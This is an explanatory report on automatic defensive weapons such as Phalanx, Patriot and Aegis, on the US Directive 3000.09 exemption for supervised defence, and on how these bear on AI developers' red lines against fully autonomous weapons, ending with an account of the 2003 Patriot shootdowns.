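# Time-critical defensive weapons and AI developers' red lines on autonomous weapons

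## Background: weapons that must fire before a person can review

Time-critical defensive weapons are guns and missile launchers that destroy incoming missiles, rockets, shells and drones before they reach a ship, base, city or vehicle. An attack may leave only seconds between first radar contact and impact, too little time for a person to review and approve each shot. Engineers have therefore designed many of these weapons to select and fire at targets on their own once a crew has switched them on. The best-known example, the American Phalanx ship gun, went to sea in 1980 aboard the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea, according to the U.S. Navy's official fact file, *MK 15* (2021).

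Companies that develop AI came to the subject decades later. Armed forces now want to use their general-purpose models, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, which are not tied to any particular weapon. Some developers have responded with red lines, which are uses they refuse to permit, whatever the customer offers or the law allows. One such use is powering fully autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, rejected contract changes in early 2026 that would have removed its safeguards against that use. The customer was the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

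Read literally, a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without a person would cover Phalanx, the US Navy's Aegis combat system and the US Army's Patriot missile batteries. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report on military AI by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists all three as weapons that can already do this under defined conditions. Yet few people who want a ban have ship guns in mind. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns on the issue, counts Phalanx and the similar Dutch gun Goalkeeper among the early autonomous weapons in *Increasing Complexity* (2023), but says they have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns. A developer that writes a red line has to decide whether it prohibits such guns, and the answer depends on what the machine and the crew each do in the few seconds available.

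### What counts as an autonomous weapon

There is no settled definition of an autonomous weapon, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes different groups using competing ones. The Pentagon's definition matters most here because the Pentagon is the customer. It appears in the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that it defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without ...".

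The word "can" in that sentence makes capability the test, so a gun that is usually under manual control still qualifies. "Further" leaves room for human decisions before activation. "Targets" covers both people and objects such as missiles and drones, which lawyers call materiel targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, describes the definition as functional rather than physical because it depends on the operator's role in targeting, not on how the weapon is built.

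Under US policy, a weapon that an operator can watch and stop while it operates is still an autonomous weapon. It is classed as "operator-supervised" ("human-supervised" in the 2012 text), and defensive weapons of this kind are exempt from an extra round of review by senior officials.

Sources label the same gun differently. Horowitz calls Phalanx an autonomous weapon system, while British military doctrine called it "automated", as Tom Watts, a scholar of air defence, notes in his evidence to the UK Parliament, *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*. Scharre wrote in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", where "generally" allows for exceptions of this kind. He and Horowitz had published a primer together a year earlier, so they hardly disagreed about the hardware. A developer's promise never to power "fully autonomous weapons" is therefore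 ambiguous unless the developer defines the term.

Most writers describe the human role in terms of a loop, and Scharre gives the clearest account of it. For a weapon, having a person in the loop means that it stops and waits for approval before each shot. With a person on the loop, it fires unless the person intervenes. With the person out of the loop, nobody can observe the weapon and correct it before the shot lands.

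Scharre notes that in the middle case, where a person supervises the machine, there is a delay between when the machine begins to fail and when the person corrects it. The delay comes partly from communications and partly from the time the person needs to notice that something is wrong and work out what to do. An operator who has a stop button but only two seconds to use it is on the loop according to the operating manual, but out of the loop by Scharre's test, which is whether correction can come in time.

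### A defensive engagement, step by step

Nearly all air defence weapons follow the same sequence, whether they fire bullets from a ship or missiles from a truck. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) surveyed them in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), still the fullest public account, and found that their basic operating principle has hardly changed since the Second World War.

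To detect a target, a radar sends out radio signals and picks up their reflections. A machine does this in every mode. Aegis's main radar can search, track and guide missiles at the same time, and can follow more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021).

**Track.** The computer uses a series of reflections to work out where the object is, how fast it is moving and where it will be next. A single reflection might come from a bird or a wave, so a track needs several, and they take time to collect.

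According to SIPRI, Phalanx classifies an object as a threat by checking whether it is getting closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and how fast it is flying. The gun engages only objects that are heading for the ship within a set range of speeds, and the crew can adjust the limits of that range by hand. These tests do not establish that the object is a missile, so anything that flies like one will pass them.

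Crews of larger systems also load the flight paths of airliners and friendly military aircraft, which the system uses to derive zones where it is safe to fire. Many missile defence systems also use identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio exchange by which an aircraft shows that it is friendly. SIPRI points out that IFF can only confirm friends. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, or a friend with a broken transponder. Close-in guns such as Phalanx rarely have IFF. At this step, the crew contributes what the radar cannot supply, such as an intelligence warning, a radio call or a sense of what would be unusual in that stretch of sky.

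If several threats arrive, the computer ranks them. Close-in guns generally take the most imminent one first. Israel's Iron Dome, which defends towns and bases against rockets, calculates where each rocket will land and may recommend letting one land if it threatens nothing of value, which saves an interceptor.

The command computer calculates a point where an interceptor can meet the target and assigns a launcher to the target. On a destroyer, the choice may be between long-range missiles, shorter-range missiles and the gun.

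Phalanx fires 20-millimetre rounds at missiles and aircraft at a rate of 4,500 a minute. Its magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds of continuous fire.

After the weapon fires, radar shows whether the target has broken up or is still coming, a step called kill assessment. If the target is still coming, the sequence starts again with less time left. The Navy's fact file describes Phalanx as the only deployed close-in weapon that performs every function from search to kill assessment on its own.

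### What changes between manual and automatic

The machine does much the same share of the first two steps in any mode. The crew's choice of mode mostly changes the later steps, especially firing. Mode names differ between systems, so the following table is simplified.

| Step | Manual | Semi-automatic | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect, track | Radar and computer | Radar and computer | Radar and computer |
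| Classify | Crew judges from the computer's data | Computer classifies, crew checks | Computer applies preset criteria, crew watches |
| Rank, assign | Crew chooses target and weapon | Computer proposes, crew can change | Computer chooses |
| Fire | Crew gives the order | Computer waits for approval | Computer fires unless the crew stops it |
| Assess | Crew reads the radar | Computer and crew | Computer, which may fire again |

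Horowitz writes that a person normally controls Phalanx directly. If more threats come in than a person can track and engage, the operator switches it to an automatic mode that responds faster than any human could.

Patriot is the clearest example of the difference between the two computer-assisted modes. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes them in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if a human operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator halts it. In either mode, the operator can still abort a missile in flight. The same person sits at the same console with the same information in both modes, but if that person does nothing, the battery holds fire in semi-automatic mode and fires in automatic mode.

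Hawley criticizes Patriot's automatic mode for being nearly all or nothing. It has few of what he calls decision leverage points, where an operator can influence an engagement while it runs. The mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. When Patriot was fielded in the 1980s, the Army told crews not to use it. Crews turned it on during the 1991 Gulf War to counter Iraq's Scud missiles because, Hawley explains, the steps of a ballistic missile engagement are too complex and too short for a person to take part in each. The mode stayed in use and was involved in the accidents of 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft.

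Aegis lies between these designs because its operators can choose which responses to automate. They write rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements, that specify the automatic action the computer takes against a target that meets specific conditions. One rule might cover a fast, low object on a collision course and leave everything else to the crew. SIPRI reports that the fully automatic setting is reserved for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

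*Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence by the British campaign group Drone Wars UK and academic co-authors, gives reasons to doubt that semi-automatic always means in the loop and automatic always means on it. It adapts a five-step scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from the most human control to the least. At the first step, people deliberate about a specific target before they start an attack. At the second, they choose from a list of targets that a program suggests. At the third, the program selects the target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the program selects the target and people have a limited time to veto it. At the fifth, the program attacks with no human involvement. Scharre would count the third step as in the loop, because the machine waits for approval. Drone Wars UK counts it as on the loop, because the person only reacts to the machine's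 choice, and argues that at machine speed the third step can effectively become the fourth. Approving a target within a few seconds, on data that only the computer has had time to examine, is not so different from letting the time for a veto run out.

### How common these weapons are

SIPRI found that at least 89 countries had automatic air defence systems in 2017, and 63 of those had more than one type. The figure is somewhat generous, since the caption to SIPRI's map describes the systems as "automatic" or "semi-automatic". *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) gives a narrower count, documenting 28 systems and at least sixty states that have operated them. Drone Wars UK cites an estimate of 2,000 ship guns and other close-in naval systems, held by more than 45 states. Over 850 Phalanxes, one such system, had been built by 2017.

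These weapons date back to the Second World War, when Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56. The push for ship guns like Phalanx came after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying missiles in 1967. Watts records that US diplomats have used this history at the United Nations, pointing to decades of "substantial State practice" in autonomous weapon functions.

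Armoured vehicles carry smaller versions of these systems, called active protection systems. Such a system, Israel's Trophy for example, detects an incoming anti-tank rocket and fires a charge or a burst of pellets at it a few metres from the hull. SIPRI identified 17 models, and ten countries whose vehicles use them. A system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop one launched from ten metres. SIPRI concludes that this is far too little time for a person to authorise or even supervise the shot. The crew can shut the system down between attacks but cannot intervene in an individual engagement.

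### A time budget for one missile

How much time does a ship have? For a missile that skims the waves, geometry sets the upper limit. The Earth curves away beneath the radar's beam, so the missile stays hidden until it is fairly close. A standard approximation for the distance at which it comes into view is

distance in km ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height),

with both heights in metres. The factor 4.12 allows for the way the atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards. Take an antenna 20 metres above the sea and a missile at 5 metres. The square roots are about 4.47 and 2.24, and the missile appears at about 27.6 km.

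At 300 metres per second, the missile then needs 92 seconds to reach the ship. At a supersonic 850 metres per second, it needs 32 seconds. The slower speed is close to that of cruise missiles used by the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen that attacked ships in the Red Sea. *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) gives the speed of those missiles as around 1,100 km/h, or 306 metres per second.

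The crew does not have all of this time to decide. Some of it goes on tracking the missile and launching an interceptor, and some on the interceptor's flight, because the two have to meet well away from the ship. The farther away they meet, the less time the crew has. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* repeats a report that US destroyers had usually stopped Houthi missiles at eight miles (about 13 km) or more. The table below shows the time left for interceptions at 13 km and 5 km. It allows 6 seconds for detection, tracking and launch, the figure SIPRI gives for Rapier, a British land-based missile system. The interceptor's average speed of 1,000 metres per second is illustrative.

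| | 300 m/s, met at 13 km | 850 m/s, met at 13 km | 300 m/s, met at 5 km | 850 m/s, met at 5 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile flies from horizon to meeting point | 49 s | 17 s | 75 s | 27 s |
| Interceptor's flight | 13 s | 13 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Detection, tracking, launch | 6 s | 6 s | 6 s | 6 s |
| Left for a person | 30 s | none (2 s short) | 64 s | 16 s |

Suppose that a trained crew needs 10 seconds to look at a track, check it against what they know and approve the shot, which is a favourable assumption for a tired crew at night. Against the slower missile, the crew has ample time to do this. Against the faster one, the crew can keep its approval only by giving up the early interception, and with it the second chance. A missile travelling at 850 metres per second hits the ship 15 seconds after a miss at 13 km, but six seconds after a miss at 5 km.

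The time available also depends on where the radar is. With the antenna on an aircraft at 3,000 metres, the same formula gives about 235 km, or more than four and a half minutes of warning even for the supersonic missile. Whether a person has time to review an attack therefore depends partly on which sensors the defender has bought and deployed.

The horizon does not hide missiles that fall from high altitude, but they come much faster than low-flying ones. The destroyer USS Carney faced Houthi anti-ship ballistic missiles in the Red Sea, and its commander, Jeremy Robertson, told reporters how long an engagement took: "From start to finish, it's anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" (Military Times, *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*, 2024). According to Task & Purpose, a military news site, the crew had to establish in that time whether the missile was inbound and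 decide how to engage it. This is good evidence that trained people can take part in an engagement of under twenty seconds, but weaker evidence of how much they decided during it. Robertson also credited the ship's systems and the crew's "pre-planned responses", which suggests that a fair part of the decision was made before the launch.

Phalanx is the gun a ship uses when its other defences have failed. On 30 January 2024 a Houthi missile got within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before Phalanx destroyed it, as a senior defence official confirmed in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024). The official would not explain why the ship had used the gun instead of its longer-range weapons. At the speed Tollast gives, the missile was five or six seconds from the hull. That was too late for anyone to start a review, though a person could have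 authorised the gun earlier to fire at such an object.

### Ten missiles at once

If ten of the slower missiles come over the horizon together, a crew willing to intercept them at 5 km has 64 seconds to approve its shots. Approving them one at a time, at 10 seconds each, it can approve six, which leaves four missiles with no approved shot against them. Approving all ten would take 100 seconds, but the missiles reach the ship in 92. If the crew wants to intercept them at 13 km, it has time to approve only three shots.

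A saturation attack has more incoming objects than a crew can handle one by one. Extra operators might help if the objects are slow, since four people working in parallel might be able to handle ten slow missiles. They would not help against a single very fast missile, because none of them would have time to review it. Another option against a group is a single decision such as "engage everything on this bearing", which keeps a person in charge of the firing, though that person no longer looks at each target. Saturation also uses up ammunition and aiming time, which no approval procedure can supply. Phalanx carries enough ammunition for 21 seconds of fire and can point at only one target at a time.

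Real attacks vary widely in how much time they give a crew to consider each target. One series of Houthi attacks that Task & Purpose describes included twelve one-way attack drones and two cruise missiles over ten hours, an average of one every 43 minutes, which is long enough for a crew to think about each one. According to the CSIS paper, Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones and 222 missiles against Ukrainian cities in October 2025. That is more than 170 drones a day, and an attacker who wants to overwhelm a defence will bunch them. The drones are slow, but their number pushes defenders towards automatic fire. Horowitz gives the same reason for Phalanx's automatic mode.

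### Deciding beforehand

When a ship's crew puts Phalanx into automatic mode, nobody approves each shot, but people have already made several decisions. A commander has authorised using the gun to protect the ship, and an operator has judged that it is time to switch modes. Someone has set the band of speeds, and the engineers fixed the three tests long before. Together these decisions amount to pre-authorisation, meaning a human decision, made before an attack, that fixes what a weapon may fire at, where and when. The doctrine statements in Aegis are written pre-authorisation.

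Horowitz takes this to be the human judgement that counts. He would stop talking about loops, because the term implies a continuous oversight that even ordinary guided weapons lack, and would ask instead who authorised the force and on what information. Officials sometimes blur the two kinds of decision. In a 2014 statement to Parliament quoted by Drone Wars UK, the British defence minister Lord Astor said that even with Phalanx "a human is required to authorise weapons release". That could equally describe a navy that approves every burst or one that switches the gun to automatic and counts the switch as the authorisation.

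The value of a decision made beforehand depends on how well the people who made it could foresee what the weapon would meet. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, observes that most sensor-triggered weapons so far have been defensive, often fixed in one place with their operators beside them, and limited to set types of target. These conditions make foresight easier, since few innocent objects fly straight at a warship at 300 metres per second. Hawley's history of Patriot shows how quickly that advantage can be lost. Patriot inherited engagement logic that made sense for Safeguard, at the edge of space in a nuclear war, but it watches lower and far more crowded air, where it is considerably more likely to mistake one track for another. Hawley calls such logic brittle, meaning that it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

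Pre-authorisation also extends beyond defence. Horowitz applies the same reasoning to a future air-to-air missile that finds its own target after launch and cannot be recalled, and to uncrewed aircraft ordered to hunt enemy bombers in a war zone. In each case, a commander has authorised the mission and is responsible for it. A developer that accepts the Phalanx ship gun simply because a human decided in advance is committed to accepting these weapons too. To allow Phalanx but refuse the aircraft, it needs limits on target, place and duration that Phalanx meets and the aircraft do not.

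## The United States rule that exempts supervised defence

The Pentagon has had limits on autonomous weapons since November 2012, when it issued the first version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon unless it fits an exemption. The exemption for supervised defence is the closest thing AI developers have to a ready-made exception for guns like Phalanx.

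The directive binds only the Pentagon. It applies to armed systems, but not to cyber tools, mines, or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also excludes anything that is not a weapon system, so software that only advises a commander may fall outside it. Tan finds it unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that gather data and then plan and carry out several steps of an operation.

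If a weapon covered by the directive is autonomous, it must pass two senior reviews unless its intended use fits an exemption.

### Is the weapon autonomous?

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Once the operator has chosen, the weapon may do nearly everything else, including tracking and ranking the targets, timing the shot and homing in. For example, a missile that steers itself to an aircraft the pilot chose is semi-autonomous.

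A "specific target group" has to be a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a type of target. In a saturation attack, an operator who sees ten missiles on the radar and orders the computer to destroy those ten has arguably selected a group, so the weapon is still semi-autonomous. If the operator instead tells the computer to engage anything fast that comes from the north, the order names only a type of target, and the weapon is autonomous because the computer picks the targets.

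Tan gives an example in which the line is unclear. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is uncertain whether the swarm may now hunt them one by one as members of the original group.

A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the same approval as one that is always autonomous. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons covers only those with no mode intended for autonomous use, so Patriot stays in the same class even if its crew always leaves it in semi-automatic mode. The definitions still overlap, because an autonomous weapon is one that "can" select and engage targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one with a narrower intended use. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, seems to meet both definitions. Tan writes that it can carry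 out a whole mission by itself, though its operator reportedly makes the final decision on each target.

### The conditions of the defensive exemption

To qualify for the defensive exemption, an autonomous weapon has to meet four conditions together.

The exemption requires an operator to supervise the weapon. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one designed to let operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is stricter than requiring a stop button, because operators must be able to use it in time, but the directive does not define unacceptable damage. The crew of an active protection system such as Trophy cannot stop an individual shot, so the system qualifies only if one mistaken shot counts as acceptable damage and the crew can switch the system off before the next shot.

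The targets must be materiel, not people. Military usage counts aircraft and vehicles as materiel even when people are inside, and the exemption does not exclude occupied ones. The two allied aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003 had crews aboard.

The weapon must be for intercepting a time-critical or saturation attack. The 2023 glossary defines neither term, so it sets no threshold in seconds or number of missiles. The same cruise missile might be time-critical for a ship that relies on its own radar but not for one that receives data from an aircraft overhead. The Pentagon applies the condition to the weapon's intended use rather than to each engagement, but commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside the conditions.

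Finally, the weapon must provide "local defense" of either a fixed installation with personnel or a platform, such as a ship or vehicle, with personnel on board. The weapon may be located elsewhere and defend the installation or platform through a network. The text sets no distance limit for what counts as local.

An exempt weapon does not need the senior review, but it must still meet the directive's other requirements. It must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. If it cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get input from an operator. Lawyers must review it, and acquisition staff must document why the exemption applies, before formal development and again before fielding. A Pentagon working group can advise on whether a weapon needs the senior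 review, but only when the service or agency concerned requests it.

### The two senior reviews

A weapon outside the exemptions needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering must also approve it before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

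At the development stage, the officials mostly judge a design and a set of plans. They verify that commanders will be able to exercise judgement, that the weapon will stay within the intended time and area, and that its targeting logic accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a test plan, a preliminary legal review and, if the weapon uses AI, a plan for following the Pentagon's AI ethics principles.

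By the fielding stage, testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators must have training that explains what the weapon can't do. Someone must be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings or data that could make it fail, and the legal review must be complete.

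Most of these tests repeat standards that every weapon under the directive has to meet. The exemption therefore mostly changes who checks the weapon, from officials near the top of the Pentagon to the service that wants it.

The exemption also affects what happens after an upgrade. A weapon that has passed senior review must go through it again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. An exempt weapon has no earlier approval, so this requirement does not apply to it. If a navy replaced the software that classifies threats for a ship gun with a general-purpose AI model, the gun would need new tests, but no Under Secretary would have to review it as long as its intended use still met the four conditions.

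### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Pentagon expanded the exemptions when it reissued the directive. Garamone (2023), reporting for the department in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, wrote that the directive's core "remains unchanged", which fairly describes the review process but not the exemptions.

| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Name for supervised weapons | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" |
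| Targets under the defensive exemption | Anything except humans | Materiel only |
| Defence of bases | Static defence of manned installations | Also networked defence from another place |
| Defence of crewed platforms | Onboard | Onboard, networked or both |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Exempt if the vehicle is on operations and the weapon is supervised and fires only at materiel |
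| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform loses its radio link | Must not select new targets by itself | No such sentence, but a weapon with an intended autonomous mode loses the semi-autonomous exemption |
| Urgent waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No such limit in the waiver clause, but a separate clause still requires legal review |

The 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon drops the word "human" without changing the meaning. The Federation of American Scientists quoted the 2012 definition as a weapon that needs no further intervention "by a human operator", and the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

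Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of the Department of Defense's rule prohibits a weapon that selects people as targets. The 2012 text exempted supervised defensive weapons from senior review "with the exception of selecting humans as targets", so a weapon that selected people had to go through that review, where officials could approve it. The word "materiel" has much the same effect in the 2023 text.

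The most important addition is the exemption for uncrewed vehicles, which is worded more loosely than the original exemption. It does not require a time-critical or saturation attack, or that the defence be local. It could be read to let a supervised drone destroy a radar many kilometres away because the radar guides missiles against other drones. It could equally be read to cover only fire at whatever is attacking the vehicle, and the text does not settle which reading is right. The original exemption was also justified by the risk that a ship's crew would die while its gun waited for approval, whereas a delay in defending an uncrewed vehicle risks only the Pentagon's equipment.

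### Three weapons in the procedure

A ship gun such as Phalanx is autonomous in its automatic mode. It is clearly exempt from senior review because the crew can halt it, it fires at missiles and aircraft, the attack leaves only seconds to respond, and there are people on board. If the navy mounts the same gun on an uncrewed vessel, the defensive exemption no longer applies because there is no crew to protect. The 2012 text would have required senior review for that gun, but the 2023 text exempts it through the clause on uncrewed vehicles.

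Take next a laser that protects an air base from drones. If an operator chooses each drone, the laser is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If it also has an automatic mode, its designers have to show that the mode is for swarms or for drones that arrive too fast to review. A single quadcopter that hovers over the fence for ten minutes is neither. (A jammer that only disrupts drones' radio links would be simpler still. The directive exempts autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, and does not require anyone to supervise them.)

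The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* reports that in February 2026 border officers at Fort Bliss, Texas, used a Pentagon laser of this kind on metallic party balloons that they had mistaken for drug cartels' drones. The officers had not coordinated with the Federal Aviation Administration, which then temporarily closed the airspace within 11 miles of El Paso's airport. By this account people made the mistake, so the incident is not evidence against automatic modes in particular. It does show that the air over a domestic base holds more harmless objects than the air in front of a warship, and a weapon's targeting criteria have to allow for that, whether a person or a machine applies them.

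Whether the exemption covers an armed robot that protects itself depends on what the robot is allowed to shoot at. The 2023 text, unlike the 2012 text, exempts an uncrewed ground vehicle on patrol whose gun automatically fires at drones diving towards it while a soldier watches by video and can stop it. If its software may also fire at people who approach the vehicle, the exemption no longer applies and the robot needs both senior reviews. The two versions may have identical hardware and differ only in their list of permitted targets, which engineers can change with a software update.

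### A human in the loop is not a requirement

The US directive does not require a person to approve every use of lethal force, though many people believe it does, and the phrase "in the loop" does not appear in its policy text. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says that the policy also does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to "a number of news reports".

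The policy requires appropriate human judgement, which the Congressional Research Service distinguishes from manual control of the weapon. People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they can do so before switching it on. Horowitz takes the same view. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" because the right level of judgement differs between weapons, settings and even functions of one weapon. Arms Control Today observes that the standard has lacked a clear definition.

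Senior review can therefore lead to a weapon's approval, but it is hard for outsiders to tell how many have been approved. According to the primer, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed or is developing lethal autonomous weapons. Congress has required an annual report on their approval and deployment through 2029, but it goes to the defence committees.

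### Waivers and loopholes

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, reviewed the original directive in 2013. It welcomed the policy as in effect the first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons, but objected that high-level officials could waive it and that it would expire within ten years. "Moratorium" overstated the policy, since the directive included a way to approve such weapons from the start. The Pentagon has since reissued the directive, so the objection about expiry no longer applies, but the waiver remains. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need if any one of the officials who would conduct it asks.

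Defenders of the policy can reasonably reply that the waiver lifts only the senior review. It leaves in place the general rules on testing, design and human judgement, and the separate duty to conduct a legal review. Secret waivers are also harder now because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. The need for a waiver can also be urgent, since an army under attack by a new kind of drone may not have months to spare.

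The vague terms are harder to defend. The US government argues that a fixed level of human control would suit some weapons and not others, and in another 2018 paper it added that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. Both arguments support a flexible standard for commanders, but they do not justify leaving "time-critical", "saturation" and "local" undefined in a clause that determines which weapons escape senior review, especially when the service that wants the weapon makes the first judgement. Tan, who thinks the directive needs no overhaul, still wants the Pentagon to clarify how its definitions apply to current systems.

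These criticisms matter more for an AI developer than for the Pentagon. If the Pentagon applies a vague exemption too broadly, it can correct itself, because it sees the weapon, the tests and the operators. A developer usually sees none of these and has to rely on the wording of the exemption.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

The wording of Directive 3000.09 may also change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Secretary of War to update it within 90 days and review it every year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September.

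No revised directive was publicly known by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a text without publishing it. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, but that does not guarantee that the public will learn of it. The 2023 text is therefore the latest version available to the public.

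Trump's order gives no instructions about defensive weapons, but it requires the update to follow the memorandum's general policy. One aim of that policy is "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could justify wider exemptions or a lighter review. But the policy also aims for all AI the military adopts to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor it and take corrective action, which would support keeping operator supervision as a condition. The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. Crowell & Moring thought the update could radically change the American approach.

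The exemption could change every year because the directive is reviewed yearly. A developer that permits "defensive systems exempt under Directive 3000.09" has agreed to whatever the next edition exempts, unless it names the 2023 text or copies out the conditions. The same is true of contracts that refer to Pentagon policy.

### The counter-drone memos of autumn 2026

While the revision was pending, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed the approvals that exempt weapons still have to obtain. A December 2025 memo had already given base commanders more discretion to defend their airspace against any drone threat and replaced about ten older memos, according to the Department of War's *Fact Sheet* on counter-drone policy. The autumn 2026 memos deal with how quickly commanders get the equipment.

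The first is dated 28 September, and the Pentagon released it on 2 October. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that officials who review counter-drone requests must now treat delay as an operational risk. The Pentagon's release, *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), gives the details. An official who denies a request must document the reasons and send them to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone body. If an official does not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office. Legal reviews should generally take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials may grant interim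 or conditional approval where tests show that the risk is low or manageable.

Hegseth signed a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. It instructs senior officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The correction removed references to a deputy general counsel who was to coordinate legal support, including a line about that lawyer's help with a review before fielding. Components now send their completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change.

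Neither Vincent's reports nor the Pentagon's release mentions Directive 3000.09, and the release says the rules on operational use of counter-drone weapons have not changed. So nothing in them suggests that Hegseth widened the exemption or removed the senior review. The memos' effect on exempt weapons is indirect but considerable. A base-defence laser with an automatic mode for swarms never goes to the Under Secretaries for review. Its main safeguards are tests, a safety review and a legal review, and the memos put pressure on both reviews.

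There is a good case for some of this, since repeating an identical safety review protects nobody and a base without a working defence is also at risk. But an official who asks for another month of tests has to record the delay as a risk, and neither Vincent nor the release describes a similar record for an official who approves a weapon too early. Much will also depend on what counts as a "material change". If a contractor updates the AI model that distinguishes drones from balloons, the laser, its mounting and its mission all stay the same, so an official with 30 days to decide could conclude that the old safety review still applies.

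## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Before the Iraq war, operational tests had shown that Patriot's computer could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, quotes Scharre's finding that nobody had corrected the fault or covered it in operator training. During the invasion in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down two allied jets, killing three airmen. An American pilot also attacked another battery whose radar was tracking the pilot's aircraft.

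Patriot's job in that war was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, and crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, according to a review by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. In each shootdown, the crews believed they were firing at one of those two kinds of missile.

### The British Tornado

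The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair flying back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It was nearly three in the morning on 23 March local time, which was still 22 March in GMT, the date most official accounts use. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry.

A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the Tornado, which had just begun to descend. The jet's flight profile matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew saw the symbol for one coming straight at them. Patriot sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew then launched an interceptor, which killed the pilot and navigator instantly. By this account, people decided to fire, and they followed their rules of engagement.

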